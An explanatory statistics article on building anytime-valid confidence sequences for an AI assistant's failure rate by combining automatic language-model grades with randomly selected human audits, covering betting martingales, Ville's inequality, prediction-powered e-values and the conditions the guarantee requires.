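# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for monitoring AI error rates with automatic graders and human audits

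## Why does an error rate that is checked repeatedly need a different kind of interval?

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals for an unknown quantity, one after each new observation. With a stated probability, all of the intervals contain the true value. Statisticians call such intervals anytime-valid because the guarantee holds however often someone looks at the data and whenever they decide to stop. They suit AI monitoring, where a team may watch a failure rate for months with no planned end and act on what it sees. Trustworthy verdicts on AI outputs are expensive, so a team can pair confidence sequences with prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method for estimating an average from many cheap predictions and a small set of true labels.

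### An assistant, a grader and some audits

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills. A second language model, the grader, marks every answer 1 for a failure or 0 for a success. Human experts also check some of the answers. These checks are called audits, and the company treats their verdicts as the truth. Each answer is randomly selected for audit with probability π = 0.1, called the audit probability. The company wants to know the failure rate, which is the average verdict the experts would reach if they audited every answer. For now, we assume that this rate is constant.

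After 10,000 answers, the experts have audited 1,000. The grader has flagged 567 of the other 9,000 as failures, or 6.3%. That figure has little sampling noise, but it measures only how often the grader flags answers. If the grader overlooks some kind of failure, grading another million answers will make the figure more precise without removing the bias. The audits don't have this bias, but there are only 1,000 of them. The experts found 78 failures, or 7.8%, and the usual 95% interval runs from 6.1% to 9.5%, so it is still unclear whether the assistant meets a tolerance of, say, 8%.

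Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use both sources. In its simplest form the estimate is the average grade plus the average audited disagreement:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - g_j)$$

Here the $\tilde g_i$ are the grades of the N unaudited answers, and $y_j$ and $g_j$ are the audit verdict and the grade for each of the n audited answers. The second term estimates the grader's bias, and adding it cancels the bias on average, however inaccurate the grader is. Suppose the experts found 33 failures the grader had missed and 10 successes it had wrongly flagged among the 1,000 audited answers. The net disagreement is 23 in 1,000, or 2.3 percentage points, so the estimate is 6.3% + 2.3% = 8.6%.

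The 95% interval adds and subtracts

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{y-g}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{g}}{N}}$$

where the two $\hat\sigma^2$ terms are the estimated variances of the disagreements and of the grades. In the example this comes to 1.4 points, for an interval from 7.2% to 10.0%. The audits alone gave 1.7 points either side. The gain comes from the first term: most disagreements are zero, so they vary less than the verdicts do.

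When failures are rare, the grader must be more accurate than one might guess to narrow the interval. In the example, it disagreed with the experts on 43 of the 1,000 audited answers. Had it disagreed on about 66, with the same net bias, the combined interval would have been no narrower than the one from audits alone, even though the grader would still have agreed with the experts more than 93% of the time. A poor grader makes the interval wider but not invalid, as long as the company has not trained the grader on the audits used to correct it.

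### What repeated looking does to a 95% interval

The 95% means that if the company repeated the whole exercise many times, stopping each time after the same preset number of audits, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true failure rate. Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference* that ordinary PPI guarantees this coverage only when the labelled sample size, here the number of audits, is fixed in advance.

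Few monitoring teams work like that. The company recomputes the interval every evening and plans to withdraw the assistant the first time the whole interval lies above 8%. Suppose the true rate is exactly 8%. On any single evening, the interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true rate by lying entirely above or below it. But each evening adds another chance of a miss, and the company will act on the first miss on the high side.

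Medical statisticians studied this problem because doctors running a trial also want to look at the results before the end. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the chance that a 5% test, repeated on accumulating data, gives at least one false finding. An interval excludes the true value exactly when the matching test rejects it, so the same figures apply to intervals. For comparison, the last column below uses simple arithmetic to give the chance if every look used entirely fresh data.

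| Number of looks | At least one false finding, accumulating data | Same, with fresh data at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | practically 100% |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Pocock's figures assume equally spaced looks and normally distributed responses with a known variance, but results are broadly similar for other data. His figures agree with a 1969 calculation by Armitage and colleagues, which the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports as 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. They also agree with Klim McPherson's 1974 result of nearly 20% for ten looks, described in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a current guideline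 for reporting trials, gives about 19% for five interim analyses, but the older calculations give that figure for ten.

The middle column rises more slowly than the last because each look reuses all the earlier data, so successive looks usually give similar results. It still climbs to 100%. The ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate at every sample size, so it misses the true error rate whenever the estimate is off by more than that. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold, the early data make up only 1% of it. The estimate's error, measured in standard errors, is then nearly independent of its earlier value and has about a 5% chance of exceeding 1.96 in either direction. In an endless stream of data, the sample grows a hundredfold infinitely many times, so the interval eventually misses the true rate.

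By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest standardised errors after t observations are of the order of $\sqrt{2\log\log t}$, which grows without limit but very slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, note that log log t is only about 5.2 when t is 10<sup>80</sup>, the number of atoms in the universe. Even then, the largest errors would be about 3.2 standard errors. This slow growth is why a thousand looks produce a false finding only about half the time, but because the growth never stops, no fixed multiple of the standard error is safe indefinitely.

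Peeking can also make an assistant look better than it is. A team that keeps auditing until the interval falls below the tolerance, then stops, will eventually declare the assistant fit even if its true error rate equals the tolerance. In 1954 Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. I doubt that many of them thought of it as cheating; one researcher quoted in the same article said it had seemed like saving money.

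Pocock's remedy was a stricter test at each look. A level of 1.58% at each of five looks, or 1.06% at each of ten, keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an illustration, the difference between two drug combinations was significant at the ordinary 5% level at the fifth look, but not at the corrected level. With this method, a trial's organisers must choose the number of looks beforehand. Later methods, known as alpha spending, leave the number and timing of looks open, but they divide the 5% chance of a false finding over a planned total sample, and according to *Sequential Analysis*, the results so far must not influence the decision to take a look. Monitoring a deployed assistant breaks both conditions, because there is no planned total and a bad day prompts people to look again.

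### Covering every look at once

The way out is to demand more of the intervals. Write θ for the failure rate, $C_t$ for the interval after t observations, and α for the error level, the permitted probability of ever missing. An ordinary 95% interval satisfies $P(\theta \in C_t) \ge 1-\alpha$ separately for each t, with α = 5%. A confidence sequence satisfies

$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha$$

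Moving "for all t" inside the probability makes the guarantee cover every evening at once. With a confidence sequence, at least 95% of monitoring efforts never produce a wrong interval. Ordinary intervals are right for 95% of monitoring efforts on any given evening, but almost all efforts that run long enough will produce a wrong interval on some evening.

Covering all times at once also covers decisions about when to stop. A stopping time is a rule for deciding at each moment, from the data so far, whether to stop or continue. "Stop on the first evening when the interval lies above 8%" is a stopping time, but "stop the evening before the estimate peaks" is not, because it requires knowing the future. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) proves that covering θ at all times at once is equivalent to covering it at every stopping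 time. The equivalence extends to times picked in hindsight, so even if a critic searches a year of dashboards for the most damning interval, the probability that it misses θ is still at most 5%.

Being free to stop early can also reduce the sample needed. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) applies the approach to survey experiments in which people choose between profiles of, for example, political candidates. A researcher can stop once an effect is distinguishable from zero, once the interval is narrow enough, or once both are true. Compared with a fixed sample size, these rules often saved more than a quarter of the sample on average. At any given sample size, an anytime-valid interval is wider than a fixed-sample one, though Howard and colleagues' constructions can keep it less than twice as wide.

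### Betting against a failure rate

Statisticians build these sequences by imagining a gambler who bets against a candidate failure rate, say 5%. The gambler bets on one audit at a time, at odds that would be fair if the true rate were 5%. The gambler's wealth starts at one unit of money and can never fall below zero. If the candidate is correct, no betting strategy makes money on average. If the true rate is higher, a gambler who bets sensibly on failures tends to grow rich, so large wealth is evidence against the candidate.

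In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's version, each audit multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(y - m)$$

where y is the verdict, m the candidate and λ the size of the bet. With m = 5% and λ = ½, a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.475 and a success by 0.975. If failures really occur 5% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.475 + 0.95 × 0.975, which is exactly 1.

The gambler may change λ from one audit to the next, as long as the choice is predictable, meaning that it depends only on what happened before the current audit. A gambler who could bet after seeing the verdict would win every round, so their wealth would not be evidence of anything.

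A process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value is a martingale. If the expected next value is equal or lower, the process is a supermartingale. Wealth in a fair game is a martingale, and in a game that is fair or worse for the gambler it is a supermartingale. (The general term for a running measure of evidence of this kind is an e-process. It covers cases where the hypothesis allows many possible distributions and the gambler counts only the worst result among many parallel games.)

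The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the fact on which everything else rests. If $M_t$ is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero, then

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

In a casino with fair odds, a gambler who starts with one unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20, however they bet and however long they play. Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 20 units. Stopping doesn't improve the odds, so the gambler's average wealth is still at most 1 at every later moment. If more than 1 in 20 such gamblers reached 20 units, their holdings alone would push the average above 1. The same argument gives a bound of 1 in 16 for reaching 16 units, and a gambler can match that bound exactly by staking everything on each toss of a fair coin, because the chance of winning four times in a row is 1 in 16.

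Markov's inequality, a more elementary result, gives the same bound for the wealth at a single moment chosen in advance. Ville's inequality extends that same bound to the entire history, a guarantee that ordinary intervals lack.

To get an interval, let the gambler play a separate game against every candidate value from 0 to 1, all on the same audits. After t audits, keep the candidates against which the wealth is still below 1/α:

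$$C_t = \{\, m : M_t(m) < 1/\alpha \,\}$$

For α = 5% the threshold is 20. In the earlier example of 1,000 audits with 78 failures, a gambler who bets λ = ½ on failure throughout ends with wealth of about 1,070 against a candidate error rate of 5%, which rules out 5%. Against 6% the wealth is only about 7, so 6% stays in the interval. The lowest candidate not ruled out is near 5.8%. Betting on successes rules out high candidates in the same way. To get both ends of the interval, the gambler splits the starting unit between the two kinds of bet, which moves each end outwards slightly.

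Playing many games at once does not multiply the chance of error, because only one candidate is the true failure rate, and the interval misses it only if the wealth in that candidate's game reaches the threshold. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most α. This bound holds over all time, so a candidate that has dropped out can stay out, even if the gambler later loses the money.

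### From Ville to prediction-powered sequences

Ville published the inequality in his 1939 thesis. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which tests hypotheses as data arrive, in a restricted wartime report of 1943 that became public in 1945. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences under that name in 1967, and Robbins and other colleagues extended them, but the subject remained a niche until around 2017. Howard and colleagues then developed intervals that don't require assumptions about the exact distribution of the data, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas made them narrower for bounded quantities such as failure verdicts. PPI developed separately. Its estimate of an average is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, which they generalised and combined with modern machine learning in 2023. In 2025,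 two groups combined PPI with confidence sequences. Kilian and colleagues produced sequences whose guarantee is approximate and improves as the data accumulate. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) gave an exact version, which requires every output to have some chance of an audit, as the company's one-in-ten draw ensures.

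## How is a confidence sequence built from automatic grades and random audits?

So far the gambler has bet only on audit verdicts. To use the grades too, the company gives every answer a number that combines its grade with its audit verdict, if it has one, and the gambler bets on those numbers.

### The corrected score

Write $f_t$ for the grade of output t (the g of the earlier formula) and $y_t$ for the verdict the experts would reach on it. The audit coin $\xi_t$ is 1 if the company audits the output, which happens with probability π, and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is

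$$Z_t = f_t + \frac{\xi_t}{\pi}\,(y_t - f_t)$$

An output's score is its automatic grade unless an audit overturns that grade. If one does, the score moves by 1/π in the direction of the verdict, to compensate for similar mistakes that nobody audited. With π = 0.1, an audited failure that the grader missed scores 0 + 10 = 10, and an audited success that the grader wrongly flagged scores 1 − 10 = −9.

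The average of this score is the failure rate, however bad the grader is. To see why, take one output and hold its grade and verdict fixed. The coin comes up 1 with probability π whatever they are, so $\xi_t/\pi$ averages 1, and

$$E[Z_t \mid \text{past}, f_t, y_t] = f_t + (y_t - f_t) = y_t$$

Averaging over the outputs that the policy (the monitored model) might produce next then gives $E[Z_t \mid \text{past}] = \theta$. The grade cancels, so the average is still $\theta$ even if the grader guesses at random or gets every output wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for several language-model judges at once, without assuming that the judges are unbiased, calibrated or independent of one another.

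In the billing example, the grader flagged 622 answers, including 55 of the audited ones, and the audits found 33 misses and 10 false flags. The scores therefore add up to 622 + 10 × (33 − 10) = 852, or 8.5% of the 10,000 answers. The earlier estimate was slightly higher, at 8.6%, because its first term left out the grades of audited answers.

### How much the grades help

Suppose now that the true failure rate is 5%. The grader misses failures in 2% of all outputs and wrongly flags successes in another 1%, so it flags 4% in total. Once the grade and the verdict are fixed, only the coin can make the score vary, and that variance is $(y-f)^2(1-\pi)/\pi$. Adding the variance of the verdict itself gives

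$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \theta(1-\theta) + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,P(f \ne y)$$

which is 0.0475 + 9 × 0.03, or about 0.32 per output. For audits alone the comparable figure is 0.0475/0.1 = 0.475, because only one output in ten yields a verdict. The grader cuts the variance by a third, so the company can reach the same precision with a third fewer outputs and a third fewer audits.

The first term would remain even if the experts audited every output. The second term, which makes up 0.27 of the 0.32, comes entirely from the 3% of outputs that the grader gets wrong. If the grader got 4.75% wrong, the variance would be the same as with no grader. A grader that passed every output would be wrong on 5%, and the variance would be 0.4975, slightly worse than with no grader.

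Grades can also be fractions. In this example, 75% of flagged outputs and about 2% of passed outputs are failures. If the company learned this from past audits and replaced grade 1 with 0.75 and grade 0 with 0.02, the variance would fall from 0.32 to 0.29.

Gao and colleagues tested a more elaborate form of this recalibration on simulated streams of 10,000 items with a true mean of 0.5. With one item in five audited at random, betting on the plain corrected score took an average of 880 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. To reach a width of 7 points, also with uniform auditing, their method needed 1,186 labels, 36% fewer than plain betting. Part of that gain came from a different betting design. When all methods used the same design and the predictions were already well calibrated, they performed about equally, though Gao's still needed fewer labels for the narrowest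 intervals.

### Betting on corrected scores

The gambler's wealth against a candidate rate m is now

$$W_t(m) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_s (Z_s - m)\bigr)$$

If m is the true rate, each factor averages 1 given the past, so the wealth is a martingale and Ville's inequality applies, provided the wealth can never go below zero. That proviso matters much more here than it did with plain verdicts. The lowest possible score is −9, and it multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ(9 + m). A gambler who bets that the rate exceeds m must therefore keep λ at or below 1/(9 + m), or in general

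$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{1/\pi - 1 + m}$$

For a bet that the rate is below m, the dangerous score is 10 and the cap is 1/(10 − m).

With a candidate of 2%, the first cap is about 0.111. On audit verdicts alone it would have been 1/m = 50. Take a bet of λ = 0.05 against that candidate, and suppose again that the truth is 5%, with the grader just described:

| What happens to the output | Corrected score | Wealth multiplied by | Share of outputs |
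|---|---|---|---|
| Graded fine, no error found | 0 | 0.999 | 95.8% |
| Flagged, not overturned | 1 | 1.049 | 3.9% |
| Audit finds a missed failure | 10 | 1.499 | 0.2% |
| Audit finds a false flag | −9 | 0.549 | 0.1% |

One audited miss raises the wealth by half, and about 400 uneventful outputs cancel that gain. One audited false flag reduces the wealth by 45%. At λ = 0.11, a false flag would reduce it by 99%, and with λ just above the cap, the wealth would become negative. The average factor is 1.0015, so the wealth tends to grow, as it should when the candidate is too low. If the true rate were 2%, the average factor would be exactly 1 for any mixture of misses and false flags.

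Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) use the same cap in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, which covers how to judge a new decision rule from data that an older rule collected. They keep their bets below 1/(ν′ + k), where ν′ is the candidate value and k corresponds to the 9 here. They also truncate their predictions, which a monitoring team could do too. If the team limits grades to at most ½, the lowest score is −4.5 rather than −9 and the gambler can bet almost twice as much, but grades become less accurate for outputs that really are failures.

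Because of the cap, the variance comparison also does not always show which method needs fewer outputs. The average growth of the logarithm of wealth gives an estimate of how many outputs a gambler needs to reach 20 units with the best constant bet. Against a candidate of 4%, close to the true 5%, the gambler needs about 18,000 outputs with the corrected scores and about 25,000 with the audits alone. Against 2%, the corrected scores take longer, at roughly 2,300 outputs compared with 1,840 for the audits alone. A gambler who bets on audit verdicts can stake heavily against a very low candidate, losing little on each success and gaining a lot on each failure. With corrected scores, a stake of that size would risk ruin on the next false flag. The grader therefore helps most in ruling out candidates close to the true rate, which also takes up most of the audits.

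### From wealth to an interval

As before, the interval consists of the candidates that the gambler has not ruled out. The gambler can't play a separate game for each of infinitely many candidates, so in practice people use a grid, as Sfyraki and Wang (2026) note in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*. A grid with a candidate at every tenth of a percentage point has about a thousand candidates, and a computer can keep a running product for each one and update it after every output.

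A grid could miss gaps or isolated groups of surviving candidates between its points. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that this cannot happen if the gambler splits the starting unit equally between the two directions and uses the same sequence of basic bets for every candidate, reducing a bet only where a candidate's cap requires it. The surviving candidates then always form a single interval, so extending the range of surviving grid points by one grid step at each end covers them all.

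Since each side starts with half a unit, it must multiply its stake by 40 rather than 20 to exclude a candidate at the 5% error level. In the billing example, the 10,000 corrected scores are 33 tens, 10 minus-nines, 612 ones and 9,345 zeros. With a constant bet of λ = 0.04, the stake against 6.7% has grown by a factor of

$$1.397^{33} \times 0.637^{10} \times 1.037^{612} \times 0.9973^{9345} \approx 48$$

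where the product uses unrounded factors. This excludes 6.7%. Against 6.8% the figure is about 32, so 6.8% stays. The same calculation for the other side puts the upper end near 10.6%.

After 10,000 answers, the confidence sequence runs from roughly 6.7% to 10.6%, compared with 7.2% to 10.0% for the ordinary interval from the same data. The sequence is wider because it remains valid even if the company checks it every evening. With the best constant bets on the 1,000 audits alone, it would run from 5.7% to 10.3%, which is about 0.7 percentage points wider. The tolerance of 8% lies inside both sequences, so the company still can't say whether the assistant meets it.

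### How large the bets should be

A bad betting rule makes the interval wider but can't make it invalid. The aim is therefore to make wealth grow quickly against wrong candidates. For small bets, the logarithm of wealth grows per output by about

$$\lambda(\theta - m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,E[(Z-m)^2]$$

The first part is the gambler's edge and the second is the loss from volatility. The best λ is the edge divided by the mean square, $(\theta-m)/E[(Z-m)^2]$. Since θ is unknown, the gambler substitutes estimates from earlier scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call a rule of this kind aGRAPA, for "approximate growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative".

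With a true rate of 5% and a candidate of 2%, the approximation gives λ = 0.094, but the exact optimum is about 0.075. The approximation is too high because false flags cause larger losses than it accounts for when the bet is this close to the cap.

Their default rule doesn't estimate the edge. It aims at candidates near the end of the current interval, using

$$\lambda_t = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}\; t\,\log(t+1)}}$$

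where $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ is the variance estimated from the scores before t. They trim the result to a half or three quarters of the largest bet the candidate permits. Their theorem covers observations between 0 and 1, so a team first shifts and rescales the corrected scores to fit that range, and the cap of 1/(9 + m) then follows from theirs. With a variance of 0.47, as in the billing data, the formula asks for more than half the cap during roughly the first 800 outputs, so the trimming decides the early bets.

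A team that cares mainly about one sample size n can replace t log(t + 1) with n in the default rule. For 10,000 outputs and a variance of 0.47, this gives λ = 0.04, the bet used above. With a constant bet, however, wealth grows only against candidates further from the truth than about λσ²/2, which is 0.9 percentage points here. However long the monitor runs, the interval will not get narrower than that on either side. If bets instead shrink at the default rule's rate, the width keeps falling roughly like $\sqrt{\log t / t}$.

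Instead of choosing one bet size, the gambler can split the starting unit among several and let each portion run. The game is still fair, because an average of martingales is a martingale. The portions with unsuitable bets shrink, and the best one soon dominates the total. Gao and colleagues bet this way, using a finite set of strategies to approximate a continuous range.

### What may change along the way

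The argument for unbiasedness used only two facts about output t: the coin had a known probability, and the verdict on t played no part in setting it or the grade. Everything learned from earlier outputs is therefore available. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, who introduced the sequential corrected score for machine-learning predictions, let both the predictive model and the audit rule depend on all past data. One round of monitoring then goes as follows:

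1. Using past data only, the company settles which version of the grader to run, how the audit probability will depend on an output, and how much to bet against each candidate.
2. The policy produces an output, and the grader grades it.
3. The audit rule assigns the output a probability, and a random number decides whether the experts see it.
4. The company computes the corrected score and updates the wealth for every candidate.
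5. If there was an audit, the company may retrain the grader on it and revise the rule and the bets.

Ordinary PPI needs separate audits for training the grader and for correcting its grades. Here each audit serves both purposes, because it corrects the audited output's grade before it helps train the grader for later outputs.

After retraining the grader, however, the company must not regrade old outputs and recompute their scores, because the new grader was trained on the audit verdicts and may reproduce them. The corrections would then shrink towards zero, while the errors on unaudited outputs would remain.

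The audit probability may depend on the current output and its grade, because the formula divides by whatever probability applied, but the bet must be fixed before the output arrives. Suppose the gambler instead bets λ = 0.05 only on flagged outputs, against a candidate error rate of 5% that happens to be true. Flagged outputs fail 75% of the time, so the wealth grows by 0.14% per output on average, and the true rate eventually drops out of the interval. The allowed size of the bet also depends on the smallest probability that the audit rule could assign, since that determines how low the score can fall.

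### Prediction-powered e-values

Zrnic and Candès based their main intervals on a large-sample approximation, but noted in an appendix that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method applies directly to corrected scores with known bounds. Two years later, Sfyraki and Wang wrote that the step-by-step algorithm and its guarantees still needed to be spelled out. Csillag and colleagues had already provided both for means, as a special case of a more general method.

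Their starting point is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. They consider e-values that are products of factors $e_t(y_t)$, one for each verdict, where the past determines the function $e_t$ and its values lie between known bounds $a_t > 0$ and $b_t$. To save on verdicts, they apply the audit correction to the factor instead of to the grade:

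$$e_t^{\text{ppi}} = e_t(f_t) + \frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}\bigl(e_t(y_t) - e_t(f_t)\bigr)$$

For a failure rate, the factor is $e_t(y) = 1 + \lambda_t(y - m)$. Putting this in gives

$$e_t^{\text{ppi}} = 1 + \lambda_t(f_t - m) + \lambda_t\frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}(y_t - f_t) = 1 + \lambda_t(Z_t - m)$$

so in this case the prediction-powered e-value is the same thing as a bet on the corrected score. The two differ only when the factor isn't a straight line in y, as in tests of independence between variables.

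Their theorem has three parts. If the original product is a valid e-value, so is the prediction-powered one. If the original is a supermartingale starting at 1, so is the new one, and the intervals obtained from it are anytime-valid. And if the original is an e-process, the new one keeps that guarantee at every finite stopping time. All three require

$$\pi_t \ge 1 - \frac{a_t}{b_t}$$

The argument given above for the score also proves that averages are preserved. The condition on π keeps the product from going negative. In the worst case, an audit replaces a predicted factor of $b_t$ with an actual factor of $a_t$, which gives $(a_t - (1-\pi_t)b_t)/\pi_t$. This is non-negative exactly when the condition holds. For a bet that the rate exceeds m, the bounds are a = 1 − λm and b = 1 + λ(1 − m), and solving for λ gives the cap 1/(1/π − 1 + m). The condition therefore limits the bets for a given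 audit probability, or equivalently sets the minimum audit probability for a given bet.

A second theorem shows that, given a small margin above the minimum audit probability, the average growth rate of the logarithm of wealth is at least the rate with a verdict on every output, minus a constant times the average distance between prediction and truth. With a perfect grader, that distance is zero, so growth would be no slower than with a verdict on every output. The constant contains the factor (1 − π)/π, which also multiplied the grader's errors in the variance and equals 9 at π = 0.1.

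Csillag and colleagues tested the method on data for which they knew every label but hid most of them. In the first study, they estimated how common diabetes was in a US health survey. The method had everyone's answers to short questions on topics such as blood pressure, smoking and weight, and it received each person's true diagnosis with probability 1%. At that rate the scores run from −99 to 100, so the bets must be tiny. A model learned to predict the diagnosis as labels came in.

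The resulting 95% interval contained the true prevalence and was narrower than the one from labelled people alone. It was also narrower than an ordinary PPI interval, even though ordinary PPI relies on a large-sample approximation and doesn't allow repeated looks. Csillag and colleagues think this is probably because ordinary PPI had to use some of its labels for training. Simply filling in the missing diagnoses with predictions gave a very narrow interval that did not contain the true prevalence.

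The second study is closer to monitoring an AI system. It tested whether the error rate of a trained classifier, which identified types of forest cover from satellite data, stayed within 0.05 of the rate measured before deployment. Because this question is one-sided, a single game is enough. The gambler bets that the rate exceeds the tolerance and raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20 units. If the true rate is below the tolerance, the bets lose money on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The grader was a second model, retrained on each new label, that predicted whether the classifier had erred. The audit probability was 0.5%.

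On an unchanged stream, no method raised an alarm. On another stream, the researchers switched a growing share of the labels, reaching all of them halfway through. The prediction-powered test crossed 20 much earlier than a test using the same labels without predictions. A test that treated the predictions as correct crossed even earlier, but this was a false alarm because the error rate had not yet passed the tolerance.

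These studies show how the methods rank more clearly than how many labels they save, because they report curves without counting the labels each method needed. Gao and colleagues provide some of the repeated runs that these studies lack. In 500 simulated runs, more than 95% of the sequences from every method they compared, including plain betting on corrected scores, contained the true mean at every step.

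### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on conditions that the company must secure through the way it runs its audits.

The scores must have known bounds. They do if grades and verdicts lie between 0 and 1 and the audit probability has a fixed minimum. A verdict that measured harm in dollars would need a fixed maximum before anyone could set a safe bet.

Every output must have a positive probability of being audited. Suppose that, in the 5% example, the company audits only flagged answers. The audits then remove the 1 point of false flags but never find the 2 points of misses, so the estimate settles at 3% no matter how much data the company collects. Zrnic and Candès guard against very small probabilities by mixing their targeted rule with uniform sampling, half and half by default in their sequential experiments.

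The company must also know the actual probability that an answer was audited. If its logs record 10% but a tenth of the selected answers are lost at random before reaching the experts, the true probability is 9%, and every correction is a tenth too small on average. Losses that depend on the answer do more damage. If the experts set aside half of the selected answers that contain a missed failure, perhaps because these take longest to judge, the misses contribute 1 percentage point instead of 2, and the estimate falls from 5% to 4%.

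Finally, the company must choose which items to audit at random. Gao and colleagues formalise this by drawing a random number for each item, independent of all the items and their labels. The company audits the item when the number falls below the audit probability $\pi_t$, which may depend on the past and the current output but not on the unseen verdict. Auditing every tenth answer doesn't qualify. Given the past, the probability of an audit is then 0 for nine answers and 1 for the tenth, so dividing by 0.1 doesn't give the right average at each step.

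A confidence sequence can also be built without random audits. In *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first general prediction-powered method for e-values that works without active data collection. A calibrated predictor gives a set of possible verdicts instead of a single grade, and the set contains the true verdict except in a known fraction of cases. For the average of a 0/1 verdict, that fraction widens the interval on both sides. If the sets miss the truth 2% of the time, the interval extends 2 percentage points further each way. More data from the monitored stream won't reduce this extra width, whereas the corresponding uncertainty with random audits keeps shrinking.

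## What other constructions exist, and what does each one assume?

The betting method needs scores with known bounds and a known, positive audit probability for every output. A company can't always provide these. Suppose it graded a million past answers, then deleted their text for privacy reasons and kept only the grades. Nobody can audit those answers any more, so their audit probability is zero. Experts can still check new answers from the same assistant, but only slowly, one at a time.

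### Approximate sequences for a pool of grades

Kilian and colleagues designed their method for this arrangement. Instead of using the coins, they assume that the pooled answers and the audited answers are independent draws from the same distribution. If the experts mostly check answers that customers complained about, the assumption fails and the interval will be wrong.

The estimate is the ordinary PPI estimate, the average grade in the pool plus the average audited disagreement. Only the interval around it changes. After n audits it extends on either side by

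$$\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1}{n\rho^2}\right)\log\frac{n\rho^2+1}{\alpha^2}}$$

$\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the disagreements plus n/N times the variance of the grades, where N is the size of the pool. $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is therefore the ordinary standard error, and the second square root replaces the usual 1.96. The company fixes the constant ρ beforehand, usually to make the interval as narrow as possible at a chosen number of audits. If it chooses 1,000 audits and α = 5%, the interval extends 3.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate after 100 audits, 3.0 after 1,000, 3.2 after 10,000 and 3.6 after 100,000.

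In the billing example, with 1,000 audits and 9,000 other graded answers, this gives an estimate of 8.6% and an interval of 6.5% to 10.7%. Betting on corrected scores gave nearly the same interval, 6.7% to 10.6%.

The formula is exact for normally distributed data with a known variance. It is derived by imagining a gambler who spreads the starting unit over a bell curve of possible bets. Audited disagreements are not normally distributed, since each is −1, 0 or 1. Kilian and colleagues justify applying the formula to such data with a theorem from the 1970s by Komlós, Major and Tusnády. The theorem shows that one can construct a sequence of normal draws alongside the real data so that the two running averages stay extremely close as the data accumulate. The central limit theorem, which justifies ordinary intervals, is not enough here because it describes the average at only one sample size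 at a time.

The result is an asymptotic confidence sequence, meaning that an exact confidence sequence exists around the same estimates and the endpoints of the two converge as $n$ grows. The exact sequence usually can't be computed. Here the gap between endpoints shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, while the interval widths shrink like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, so the gap eventually becomes negligible relative to the widths.

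The approximation also doesn't require known bounds. For example, a verdict that measures harm in dollars needs no fixed maximum, as long as extreme values are rare enough that a moment of order slightly above two is finite (a slightly stronger condition than finite variance).

The company can also choose how much weight to give the grader. A variant called PPI++ sets the weight from the audits, as the covariance of verdicts and grades divided by the variance of the grades. Kilian and colleagues tested this on simulated predictions equal to the truth plus noise. When the noise had three times the standard deviation of the truth, the best weight was 0.10. Compared with using the labels alone, their variance formula then gives an interval three times as wide for plain PPI and 5% narrower for PPI++. The billing grader is good enough that the choice of weight matters little. Its best weight is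 about 0.78, which would make the interval about 3% narrower than plain PPI's if the pool were very large.

### Coverage from a late enough start

An approximate method makes a weaker promise. Kilian and colleagues prove that

$$\liminf_{m\to\infty}\; P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n \ge m) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If the company ignores every interval before the m-th audit, the chance that at least one later interval misses is at most α in the limit of large m. The theorem does not give a value of m that is large enough.

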